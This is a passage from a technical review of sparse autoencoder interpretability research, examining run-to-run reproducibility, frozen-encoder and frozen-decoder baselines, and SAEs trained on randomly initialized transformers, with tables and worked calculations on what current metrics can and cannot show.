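Liu used this baseline in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*. The SAEs were trained on 128-dimensional activations from a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20, when the decoders of different runs were still indistinguishable from random dictionaries. Agreement between runs kept rising for more than a thousand epochs and levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times the random value. On Pythia-410M, long training raised it to 4.3 to 4.7 times the random value.

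The larger ratio doesn't mean that the Pythia SAEs agreed more. In the 128-dimensional case the random value is 0.30, so even identical dictionaries would have a ratio of 3.3. Random matches are weaker in Pythia's larger space, so higher ratios are possible. A ratio is useful for ruling out chance, but comparisons between models also need the cosines themselves.

*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, reports a similar delay. With limited computation, reconstruction appeared to have converged while decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of the random value. The runs could therefore have shared very few features. If the random value were 0.30, for example, a 1.5% rise would correspond to exact matches for about 0.6% of the latents. Longer training increased decoder similarity, but agreement about when latents fire lagged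 behind.

These results concern early training, and they don't contradict the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found after 8 billion tokens. They show that a flat loss curve is weak evidence that the dictionary is finished. Since 73,728 random directions can explain around 0.43 of the variance, an SAE can improve a lot before its decoder has to learn anything specific.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found the same gap at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They used Paulo and Belrose's matching rule to compare BatchTopK SAEs of about 16,000 latents with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens.

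| Training tokens | Same partner by encoder and decoder | Also cosines of at least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% |

At 5 million tokens, reconstruction and the accuracy of single-latent probes were already close to the reference. More data did not consistently improve the automated interpretability score. Those tests alone would give little reason to train longer, even though 98% of the latents had no close match in the reference.

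The agreement in the middle column may partly come from shared starting weights, and agreement is evidence about the activations only if the SAEs start from independent weights. Ghosh and colleagues print three matched pairs from their ReLU SAEs, and in two of them both latents have the same number (2782 with 2782, and 1507 with 1507). With thousands of latents, this would be very unlikely unless the SAEs began with the same random weights. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about the Gemma Scope SAEs, which all started from one seed, so matches between different layers may partly reflect that seed.

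Even then, agreement doesn't prove recovery, because two runs can make the same mistake. If dogs and leashes nearly always occur together, every run may merge them into one latent. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting agreement alongside reconstruction. This is sensible, but agreement only measures whether a result is repeatable.

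### Could a random-looking dictionary be right?

A defender of SAEs can reply that a correct dictionary might itself look random, because random directions are a good way to store sparse features. This is true in SynthSAEBench, where a true feature's highest cosine with any other feature averages about 0.15, compared with about 0.16 for fully random directions. The angles between a dictionary's directions therefore can't show whether it is correct.

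But this doesn't explain poor agreement between runs. If two SAEs trained from different seeds had found the same directions, their latents would match with cosines near 1, even if each dictionary looked random on its own.

The storage argument also has a limit that matters for SAEs. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish between storing features as directions and reading them with a linear map. If k of m features are active, about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough to store them, provided the reader can use a nonlinear procedure to work out which are active. A linear reader that must succeed on every combination needs roughly k² log m dimensions. Adding a bias and a nonlinearity after the linear step, as an SAE encoder does, barely reduces that requirement.

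Typical combinations of features are easier to read. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that about k log m dimensions are enough for a linear readout of k active features out of m, if the feature directions are random and occasional failures are allowed. With 73,728 features in 2,304 dimensions, the formula guarantees a clean separation of active from inactive features, with a 1% chance of failure, for up to about 17 active features. The guarantee is conservative, so the readout may work with somewhat more active features in practice.

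At an L0 of 160, an SAE with the correct feature directions could still misidentify which features are active. Suppose Gemma had 73,728 random feature directions with 160 active at equal strength, and an SAE had exactly the right directions in both its encoder and decoder. Interference would typically shift each reading by about 0.26, as with the random directions considered at the start. The 160 largest readings would then include only about 114 of the active features and 46 inactive ones. With 20 active features, the same SAE would make almost no mistakes. Random directions can therefore store many more features than a one-step encoder can read.

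Two runs could also find different features and both be right if the model has many more features than an SAE has latents. If each of the Pythia SAEs drew its 32,768 latents at random from one large pool of true features, an overlap of 42% would imply a pool of about 78,000. In a set of nine SAEs, only 0.58⁸, or 1.3%, of one SAE's latents would then be missing from all eight others. Paulo and Belrose trained nine and found that about 35% were missing.

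Some directions turn up in nearly every run, while the rest either come from a far larger pool or don't correspond to fixed features at all, so the latents don't all come from one evenly sampled pool. The latents that fire least often were typically found in only one SAE. The tests on artificial data give some reason for caution about these, since SAEs mostly failed to recover the rare features.

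## Sparse autoencoders with a frozen encoder or decoder

Researchers can test what training adds to an SAE on a real model by freezing part of the SAE at random values and measuring how far its scores fall. Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder and the decoder in turn, and these partly random SAEs scored nearly as well as ordinary ones on several tests. The implications of this result depend on how much the rest of each SAE could still learn.

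### Three partly random SAEs

The experiment has three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder vectors keep their random starting values, and only the encoder and the biases learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The decoder vectors can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start. The encoder learns freely.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder vectors keep their random values, so each latent responds to a random projection of the activation. The thresholds and the decoder still learn.

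Korznikov and colleagues trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. Training each SAE on 500 million tokens of web text took about 12 hours on one A100 GPU. They used BatchTopK and JumpReLU, varied L0 from 80 to 320, and gave the most detailed results at 160.

The random vectors came from one of two distributions. Uniform vectors are equally likely to point in any direction. Covariance-matched vectors come from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as Gemma's activations, so they favour the directions in which those activations vary most. Covariance-matched vectors are not purely random, because the 2.66 million distinct entries in their covariance matrix are estimated from data. The main comparisons use whichever kind worked better for each baseline, which was covariance-matched for the frozen decoder and uniform for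 the other two.

The results for Gemma's layer 12 at an L0 of 160 are below. Each cell gives BatchTopK first and JumpReLU second.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.72 / 0.70 | 0.85 / 0.84 | 0.72 / 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, uniform | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.66 / 0.67 | 0.72 / 0.74 | 0.73 / 0.74 |
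| Frozen decoder, uniform | 0.43 / 0.46 | 0.67 / 0.70 | 0.77 / 0.77 | 0.56 / 0.59 |
| Frozen decoder, covariance | 0.57 / 0.58 | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.80 / 0.79 | 0.55 / 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder, uniform | 0.48 / 0.61 | 0.64 / 0.64 | 0.73 / 0.75 | 0.64 / 0.62 |
| Frozen encoder, covariance | 0.11 / −0.02 | 0.61 / 0.65 | 0.68 / 0.72 | 0.40 / 0.42 |

Guessing scores 0.5 in probing, and an edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5 in causal editing. The standard deviations are 0.01 to 0.04 for probing and 0.02 to 0.05 for editing, so many of the smaller differences could be noise.

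To compute the automated interpretability score, Korznikov and colleagues randomly sampled 200 latents from each SAE, excluding those with an activation frequency below one in a million. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, described each latent from up to 15 of the passages that activated it most. The average score was 0.90 for the fully trained BatchTopK SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one (0.87 in the abstract).

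The frozen encoder did much worse. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, so its average can't be higher than about 0.79. The fully trained SAE averaged 0.90, so at least two thirds of its latents must have scored above 0.7.

### The argument

The case against taking these scores as evidence has four steps:

1. If a high score shows that an SAE has learned the model's features, an SAE that has not learned them should score much lower.
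2. The baselines have not learned the model's features.
3. The baselines score about as high as fully trained SAEs.
4. High scores therefore don't show that an SAE has learned the model's features.

Even if every step of the argument is right, it doesn't support the stronger conclusion that SAEs learn none of the model's features, because a bad test can give a good dictionary and a bad one the same score.

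The first step is hard to dispute, since passing a test that everything passes isn't evidence of anything. The claims that the baselines score as high as trained SAEs and that the baselines have not learned the features are both weaker than they seem.

### No single baseline matches on everything

The abstract compares the baselines with fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The baseline scores for interpretability and editing come from the soft-frozen decoder, but the one for probing comes from the covariance-matched frozen decoder. With BatchTopK, the soft-frozen decoder scores only 0.66 in probing, and the covariance-matched frozen decoder scores only 0.55 in editing, not much better than making no edit.

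Picking the best baseline separately for each test inflates the baselines' apparent score, much as picking the best latent in a dictionary does. A fair comparison would use a single baseline that performs well on every test. The soft-frozen decoder comes closest, but it falls 0.13 behind the fully trained BatchTopK SAE when the classifier can use five latents instead of one. All the baselines fall further behind on that test than the headline suggests. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that learned latents complement each other better.

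The other two layers give a similar picture for probing. These are the BatchTopK results, with uniform starting vectors throughout:

| Layer and SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 19, fully trained | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 19, soft-frozen decoder | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 19, frozen decoder | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
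| Gemma 19, frozen encoder | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Llama 16, fully trained | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Llama 16, soft-frozen decoder | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Llama 16, frozen decoder | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Llama 16, frozen encoder | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.49 |

Causal editing scores are close to 0.5 for every SAE in this table, including the fully trained ones. The baselines match the fully trained SAEs here only because editing these layers barely works with any dictionary. This may be because the information has already moved to a later token. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that in Gemma-2-2B, information about a word's letters has moved to the final token by layer 18. If facts about Paris move in the same way, changing the activation at "Paris" in these layers is too late to affect the output.

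Layer 12 is the only one of the three layers where causal editing can be used to tell a good dictionary from a bad one, and there the soft-frozen decoder matches full training. At an L0 of 320 it reaches 0.78, higher than any score from the fully trained BatchTopK SAE. This could be noise, or the limit on movement could help by keeping decoder vectors apart. Two vectors that both move as far as the limit allows toward the same direction still have a cosine similarity of only about 0.36.

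### What the encoder learns when the decoder is frozen

An SAE with a frozen decoder still has about 170 million trainable parameters in its encoder. Probing and automated interpretability depend only on the encoder, so for these evaluations this SAE is a trained system.

It's easy to see from the gradients how an encoder can learn something about the data while its decoder stays random. Write w_j for the decoder vector of latent j, and x − x̂ for the part of the activation that the SAE has failed to reconstruct. Whenever latent j is active, gradient descent on the squared error changes its two vectors in these proportions:

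change in encoder vector ∝ (w_j · (x − x̂)) x

change in decoder vector ∝ z_j (x − x̂)

Each encoder update is a multiple of x, a real activation. The multiplier is positive when adding more of w_j would have reduced the error and negative when it would have increased it. Over many tokens, the encoder vector becomes its random start plus a weighted sum of real activations. It can therefore turn toward directions in which Gemma's activations vary, even if w_j is meaningless.

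In the frozen-encoder SAE, the decoder is trained instead. Each decoder vector moves toward the average of what is missing from the reconstruction when its latent fires. The latent still fires on inputs that lie far along a random direction, but the vector it adds to the reconstruction is learned from the data.

If learning matters, each baseline should do worst on the test that depends on its frozen half. This roughly holds at layer 12. With uniform vectors and BatchTopK, the frozen encoder scores lower in one-latent probing (0.64 against 0.67) and the frozen decoder scores lower in editing (0.56 against 0.64). The pattern is the same with JumpReLU. The probing difference does not hold elsewhere. The two baselines score about the same on Llama, and which one scores higher on Gemma's layer 19 depends on the architecture.

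Poor reconstruction is another possible cause of the editing difference. The experimenters decode the edited latents back into an activation, so reconstruction error could spoil an edit regardless of what the directions represent. The covariance-matched frozen encoder, which reconstructs almost nothing, scores 0.40 to 0.42 in editing, worse than no edit.

### How much a cosine of 0.8 allows

The soft-frozen decoder is the strongest baseline, and Korznikov and colleagues use a geometric argument to show that it can't have learned the model's features. Take any feature direction chosen independently of the random starting vectors. For a decoder vector to point exactly along it, its starting vector must already have a cosine of at least 0.8 with that direction. They bound the probability of this for one random vector by

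exp(−2,304 × 0.8² / 2) ≈ 6 × 10⁻³²¹

Multiplying by 73,728 latents gives less than 10⁻³¹⁵, so practically no feature is within exact reach of any latent.

The calculation is correct, but it rules out only exact alignment. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction has a perpendicular component of length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, which is 29 times the chance cosine of 0.021. Training can point that component in a learned direction. Of the 73,728 latents, the one closest to the learned direction starts at a cosine of about 0.09 with it and can reach 0.67.

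Latents can also combine. Suppose eight latents all lean as far as possible toward the French direction and are equally active. Their French parts add up to 8 × 0.6 = 4.8, while their random parts, which are nearly perpendicular to each other, add up to only 0.8 × √8 = 2.3. The sum has a cosine of 0.90 with French. A dictionary of 73,728 latents could be divided into more than 9,000 such groups, and at an L0 of 160, twenty groups could be active at once.

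The results also suggest that this freedom matters a great deal. The uniform frozen decoder and the soft-frozen decoder start from the same kind of random vectors and differ only in whether those vectors can move. With BatchTopK, allowing movement raises explained variance from 0.43 to 0.79, more than four fifths of the gain from full training. It also raises the editing score from 0.56 to 0.73. In probing, the soft-frozen decoder is slightly worse with one latent and clearly worse with five.

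The soft-frozen SAE is therefore evidence that a decoder can do well without any latent that closely matches a feature. This matters because people often treat a single decoder vector as the direction of a concept. But the soft-frozen SAE is a poor example of an SAE that has learned nothing.

Korznikov and colleagues have since tried tighter limits, up to a cosine of 0.95, a much stricter test of the decoder. At 0.95, the part of each decoder vector perpendicular to its initial direction shrinks to 0.31, still 15 times the chance value. It then takes about forty latents whose perpendicular parts point the same way to reach a combined cosine of 0.90, and at an L0 of 160 only four groups of that size could be active at once. But the encoder is as free to learn as before, so no limit on the decoder can remove learning from the probing or interpretability tests.

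### Lazy training

The choice of 0.8 comes from a hypothesis about how SAEs train. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that they are in a lazy training regime, a term from work by Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2019). A network with weights w trains lazily if the weights stay so close to their random start w₀ that a linear approximation describes the network throughout:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀)

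The gradient in this formula depends only on the random initialization, so it acts as a fixed set of random features. Training then amounts to fitting a linear readout on those features, which has the same limits as any other readout on a random expansion. The network can fit its data well without learning new features.

The evidence comes from one JumpReLU SAE with an L0 of 160. Its explained variance was 0.80 after 5% of training, when most decoder vectors had moved little. It was 0.82 after 10%, when the cosines between the decoder vectors and their starting values were still concentrated near 0.8, and 0.86 at the end of training. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that most of the gain in reconstruction comes from "vanishingly small adjustments" to both the encoder and the decoder.

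This may be a reasonable description of the first few steps, but a cosine of 0.8 corresponds to a turn of 37°, and the difference between the old and new vectors is 63% as long as the vectors themselves. A linear approximation can easily fail over that distance. It also fails in an SAE whenever training changes which latents fire on an input, and the histograms give little evidence of such changes because they cover only the decoder.

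They also stop after a tenth of the training. In Ghosh and colleagues' work on the same layer of Gemma, only 29% of the latents after 50 million tokens, the equivalent of this 10% mark, had a close match in an SAE trained on 500 million. Their dictionaries were narrower and used BatchTopK, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that many latents keep changing direction long after the reconstruction has nearly converged.

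The soft-frozen results are evidence against the strict form of the lazy hypothesis. The soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE, whose decoder vectors must stay within a cosine of 0.8 of their starting directions, leaves 45% more variance unexplained than the fully trained one at Gemma's layer 12, and 66% more at layer 19. The limit would not worsen reconstruction if the vectors stayed within it anyway, so full training must move at least some of them further, which improves reconstruction.

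### The frozen encoder as a test of width

The frozen encoder comes closest of the three to testing width alone. Its latents fire on random projections, and training can adjust only their firing thresholds. In probing and interpretability work, almost everything a researcher sees comes from the random expansion.

It falls furthest behind in one-latent probing at layer 12, with 0.64 against 0.72 for the fully trained BatchTopK SAE. Across the three layers and both architectures, the gap is between 0.05 and 0.12. The score is still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so random latents carry information about sentiment, language and the other concepts in the test. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since some of 73,728 latents will match a concept by chance.

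The experiment did not vary dictionary size, however, so it can't show how much of the score is due to width. With 2,304 random directions instead of 73,728, the highest cosine similarity expected by chance with a given direction would fall only from about 0.09 to 0.07. A dictionary no wider than the activation might still get most of the 0.64 score, since many random latents respond to prominent concepts such as the language of a text.

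The results depend on how the random vectors are chosen. The covariance-matched frozen encoder explains 0.11 of the variance with BatchTopK and a negative fraction with JumpReLU, which is worse than always guessing the average activation. A single dominant direction is probably responsible. It holds 77% of the variance at the neighbouring layer 13, and vectors drawn to match such a covariance would nearly all lie close to that direction or its opposite, so thousands of latents would respond to the same thing. At layer 19 the same baseline explains 0.52 of the variance, so the failure isn't a general property of random encoders.

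The interpretability scores need similar caution. The paper's examples come from the top of a sample of 200, so the frozen encoder's latent that fires on the names of sports teams is weak evidence that random directions can be as meaningful as learned ones.

An older experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), described in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, shows how easily such descriptions arise. Annotators read sets of sentences from the extremes of directions in BERT, an early language model. They found a pattern in 80% of the sets for 25 coordinates and 82% of the sets for 33 random directions, but in only 14% of 29 random sets of sentences. Sentences at the extreme of a direction therefore tend to share a real theme even when the direction is random, so a theme isn't evidence that the model uses the direction. One coordinate also received three confident but incompatible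 descriptions, each based on a different collection of text.

All three baselines are partly trained. Korznikov and colleagues also compare trained SAEs with completely random ones on CLIP, the image model, but only by showing the images that activate selected latents.

### From doubt about SAEs to doubt about the tests

Korznikov and colleagues now draw a more careful conclusion than they did in February 2026, when their abstract ended by suggesting that SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". A first-person summary on the paper's Hugging Face page more bluntly called them "barely better than random baselines".

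In the abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Korznikov and colleagues instead blame the current metrics, which they conclude are "insufficient to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features". They offer the baselines as a protocol for future work. They also specify that three of the four architectures failed on the artificial data, where TopK had done much better.

The experiment supports the revised conclusion but not the February one, which needed baselines that had learned nothing, and the experiment included none. One-latent probing scores for a fully trained SAE and a partly random one differ by a few hundredths. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found that SAEBench scores are also noisy when researchers re-evaluate the same SAE with a different seed. A probing score of 0.72 is therefore weak evidence about the decoder.

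### Expander SAEs

Freezing can also serve a practical purpose. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) fixes at random which coordinates each latent's decoder vector may use. Training sets the values at those coordinates, and all other entries stay at zero. The encoder is the transpose of the decoder, so each latent reads from the same coordinates it writes to. The name comes from expander graphs, in which any small group of latents touches many different coordinates, making different groups hard to confuse.

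One of these SAEs, for Qwen2.5-3B, has 16,384 latents that each use seven of the 2,048 coordinates. Its decoder has about 115,000 learned values, 293 times fewer than an ordinary decoder. Mendoza-Smith replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how much of the model's predictive ability remained, on a scale where deleting the activations scores 0 and leaving them unchanged scores 1. The expander SAE scored 0.83 and the ordinary one 0.98. The expander SAE's reconstruction errors were much larger, at 76% of the activation's length compared with 49% for the ordinary SAE.

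A similar geometric argument shows that these SAEs are more tightly constrained than the soft-frozen decoder. If a feature direction is spread evenly over 2,048 coordinates, its cosine with a vector that is nonzero in only seven coordinates is at most √(7/2,048), or about 0.06, which is only 2.6 times the chance value.

Mendoza-Smith compared SAEs with different degrees of freedom on the smaller Pythia-70M, which has 512 coordinates. Two language models rated the coherence of 25 latents from each SAE on a scale from 1 to 5.

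| Coordinates per latent | Highest cosine with an evenly spread direction | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.12 | 2.83 |
| 200 | 0.62 | 3.72 |
| 512 (ordinary SAE) | 1 | 3.59 |

With 200 coordinates, a latent can align with a feature about as closely as a soft-frozen decoder vector can, and both are about as easy to describe as ordinary latents. Coherence is clearly lower with only seven coordinates. The samples are small, with standard errors of about 0.2, and the SAEs were trained on only 200,000 tokens. Still, the ratings fit the view that latents become easier to describe as they gain freedom to learn, and that they need much less than complete freedom.

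The random pattern also helps. When Mendoza-Smith drew the 200 coordinates from a few fixed blocks, so that many latents had the same set, the fraction of latents that never fired rose from 0.7% to 6.2%.

### Frozen and random dictionaries in other settings

Nobody appears to have published a direct rerun of the experiment on language models. The closest thing to a replication uses satellite data. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) trained SAEs on AlphaEarth and Tessera, two systems that summarize each 10-metre square of land in 64 or 128 numbers. They compared SAEs of 1,024 latents, 16 of them active, with a BatchTopK SAE with a frozen decoder.

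Benson and colleagues measured how specific the latents were by counting how many of 20 groups of concepts, such as water or cropland, each one tracked. On AlphaEarth, 88% of the latents in a trained SAE tracked at most one group, as did 89% with the frozen decoder. The raw dimensions tracked a median of 12 groups. Benson and colleagues attribute the SAE results to sparsity. To count as tracking a group, a latent had to fire on at least 30% of the group's squares or at least 30% of all the other squares. The average latent fires on 1.6% of squares, and most tracked no group at all.

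The trained SAE left 2.7% of AlphaEarth's variance unexplained, and the frozen decoder left 22%. On Tessera the figures were 8.4% and 47%. As in Gemma, the frozen decoder matched the trained one on a test of individual latents but did much worse on reconstruction. Here the test was specificity, which a sparse code passes automatically.

Reconstruction comparisons are only fair at equal sparsity, and not all studies match it. In an experiment on image models in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), the SAEs with random decoders had between about 390 and 1,180 active latents, but still reconstructed worse than trained SAEs with fewer active latents.

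Random encoders can also fail clearly. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses SAE latents to match items between pairs of collections, such as formal mathematics libraries or medical vocabularies. It compares items by the latents they activate and gives rare latents more weight. The control replaced the encoder with a random one of the same width (131,072 latents) and sparsity.

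The trained SAE did significantly better than the random encoder in 16 of 17 comparisons. On formal mathematics it led by 0.10 to 0.55 in mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the right match always comes first. Width and sparsity were equal, so the trained encoder must account for the difference. The random encoder also did worse than the raw activations throughout. We would expect this because random expansions tend to amplify noise. Two versions of the same theorem have similar but not identical activations, and would share only a minority of their random latents.

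Causal tests can also become more discriminating if they limit how many latents an edit may change. RAVEL doesn't limit how many latents its mask can select. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, point out that editing is trivial if the experimenter may change many latents, even when the latents are random. Their test uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". For each sentence, they look for a few latents to remove and a few to add so that the model behaves as if a name or the order of the names had been different. They then compare the result with the effect of replacing the whole activation. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, sparse control on a specific task does distinguish trained dictionaries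 from ones with frozen random directions.

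## Sparse autoencoders trained on untrained networks

Korznikov and colleagues randomized part of the SAE and left the language model unchanged. The reverse experiment is to train the whole SAE on a randomized network. If latents from a network that has learned nothing can be described as well as latents from a trained one, a good description is poor evidence of what the trained network has learned.

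Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on untrained versions of Pythia, a family of open language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They first called the paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They renamed it *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. The new title attributes more of the problem to the metrics.

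### Similar descriptions from trained and random networks

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

- **Trained.** The ordinary Pythia model.
- **Step 0.** The model's weights before any training, which Pythia's developers published.
- **Fully re-randomized.** Gaussian noise replaces every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix.
- **Re-randomized with trained embeddings.** The same, except that the model keeps its trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, and the matrix that turns its final activations into predictions.
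- **Noise control.** The trained model receives fresh Gaussian noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same word has a different vector every time it appears.

All the SAEs used TopK with an expansion factor of 64 and 32 active latents, and were trained on 100 million tokens of text. For each SAE, a language model described 100 randomly chosen latents. It then read passages with some tokens marked and predicted, from the description alone, whether the latent fires on the marked tokens. The score is an AUC, so random guessing would score 0.5.

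The trained and random networks had similar scores across model sizes and layers, while the noise control stayed near chance. Heap and colleagues list individual scores for 16 latents from each version of the largest model. These average 0.85 for the trained network, 0.84 for step 0, 0.87 for both re-randomized networks and 0.49 for the noise control. Samples of 16 are too small to rank the first four, but they show no clear advantage for the trained network.

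Training the SAEs ten times longer on two of the smaller models gave much the same results, as did scoring whole passages without marked tokens, the method Karvonen and colleagues use in SAEBench.

### Reconstruction and the loss-recovered score

Explained variance was also broadly similar for trained and random networks, and often far lower for the noise control. This similarity is hard to interpret because a single direction can account for most of the variance in the middle layers of a trained Pythia model, but not in those of a random one.

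Another common metric, loss recovered, has no useful meaning for a random network. It measures how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation:

loss recovered = (L_SAE − L_zero) / (L_original − L_zero)

Here L is the prediction loss when the activation is replaced by the reconstruction, replaced by zeros, or left unchanged. Suppose a trained model has a loss of 2.8 with the reconstruction, 10.8 with zeros and 2.5 with the original activation. The SAE then recovers 8.0/8.3, or 96%, of the lost performance.

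If a random network spreads its predictions evenly over Pythia's vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens, its loss is about ln(50,000), or 10.8, with or without the activation. The score's denominator, the difference between these two losses, is then close to zero, so tiny chance differences determine the score.

In an appendix to SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the predictions with those of the intact network instead of with the real text. They trained SAEs with about 16,000 latents on layer 10 of Pythia-1B, before and after the model was trained. They then measured the KL divergence from the intact network's predictions when the layer's activation was replaced with zeros and when it was replaced with the SAE's reconstruction. The score is the fraction by which the divergence is lower with the reconstruction than with zeros. The SAEs on the trained model scored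 significantly higher, even though their reconstructions changed its predictions more in absolute terms. A random network's predictions barely depend on the activation, so replacing it with zeros changed them less, leaving less divergence for a reconstruction to avoid.

### Latents for single tokens

Heap and colleagues suspected that similar scores were hiding different kinds of latents. To check, they took the passages that activate a latent most and measured how its activity was spread over different tokens:

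token entropy = −Σ p_t log p_t

where p_t is the share of the latent's total activity that falls on token t. The entropy is 0 if the latent fires on only one token, and rises as its activity spreads over more of them.

Averaging the printed examples from Pythia-6.9B separately for the earlier and later layers gives the following, with eight latents behind each number:

| Network | Description score, layers 0–12 | Description score, layers 16–28 | Token entropy, layers 0–12 | Token entropy, layers 16–28 |
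|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Step 0 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Fully re-randomized | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Re-randomized, trained embeddings | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Noise control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

As depth increases, entropy rises and descriptions become less accurate in the trained network, while entropy stays low and descriptions remain good in the random networks. All eight of the trained network's latents from layers 16 to 28 have entropy above 0.4, but none of the 48 latents from the random networks does. The plots for the full samples show the same trend.

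The random networks' latents are mostly easy to describe because they track a single token or word fragment. One fires on "record" (score 0.97) and another on the ampersand (score 1.00). Some combine a few unrelated tokens, such as "literature" and the beginning of "Palestinian". The trained network also has single-token latents, but one of its later ones fires on parts of many celebrities' names (entropy 0.64, score 0.90).

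A latent is a better candidate for an abstract concept if its activity is spread over many tokens (high entropy) and a description still predicts it well. High entropy alone isn't enough, because the noise control has the highest average entropy and its latents are meaningless. Four of the trained network's 16 printed latents have an entropy above 0.4 and a score above 0.8, compared with none from the random networks or the noise control.

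This supports a common reply to the paper, that automated descriptions favour single-token latents. "Fires on the word 'record'" is an easy rule to find and apply, whereas a concept that appears in many different words is harder to describe. A trained network can therefore score lower because its latents are more interesting. The reply explains the result, but a high average score still doesn't show that the network learned anything.

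In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues had already trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer language model with random weights. They also found many single-token latents. Other latents fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could not find descriptions of them that made much sense. They concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the tokens alone provide. They judged this by inspecting latents, which is more subjective than computing a score but made it easier to notice what kinds of latents they had.

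### How a random network can look sparse

Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why an SAE works on activations from an untrained network. The text may already have a sparse structure that the random layers preserve, or the random layers may make activations look sparser.

The argument for preservation is short. Suppose an input x is a sum of a few feature directions plus a little noise:

x = Dz + noise

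The columns of D are the feature directions, and z contains their strengths, most of them near zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W · noise

Multiplying by a large random matrix changes the directions but not their strengths z. It typically changes the cosine between two directions by at most about 1/√d, or 0.016 in the 4,096 dimensions of Pythia-6.9B. Nearly perpendicular directions therefore stay nearly perpendicular, and the SAE's task is similar before and after the multiplication.

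Every occurrence of a token starts with the same embedding. Each layer adds its output to the activation it received, so the embedding remains part of the sum. Even after many random layers, occurrences of the same token can therefore have similar activations, and an SAE can reduce its error by giving common tokens their own latents.

To test for amplification, Heap and colleagues generated artificial inputs from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. They passed these inputs through a random network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, and did the same with Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation. They then trained SAEs on the inputs and on the outputs.

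SAEs needed much less activity to reconstruct the sparse inputs than the noise inputs. The difference was much smaller for the outputs, which suggests that a random network's output looks fairly sparse whatever the input. In a similar test with real word vectors and Pythia's embeddings, both the embeddings and the matching noise became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through the random network.

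Some of this may come from the shape of the distribution. By a rough calculation, a random network of this size reduces the effective dimension of evenly spread Gaussian inputs from 256 to about 140. A lower effective dimension makes sparse reconstruction easier even if the data contain no features. The random layers could therefore raise SAE scores without creating superposition.

Amplification also can't explain the descriptions by itself. In the noise control, a language model processed random vectors, and the resulting latents could not be described. The model had trained weights, so the control doesn't directly test random layers, but it suggests that describable latents depend on each token having a consistent vector. Preservation seems the better explanation for the single-token latents. Heap and colleagues leave open which mechanism matters more.

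A random network acts as a fixed expansion of its input, much like the reservoir in reservoir computing, and the SAE learns which combinations of the network's outputs are useful for reconstruction. The random network preserves some useful information about the input. Karvonen and colleagues report that classifiers on the full activations of Pythia-1B were 94% accurate when the model was trained and 84% accurate when its weights were random. Many of their tasks, such as recognizing a text's language or news topic, are fairly easy to do just from the words the text contains.

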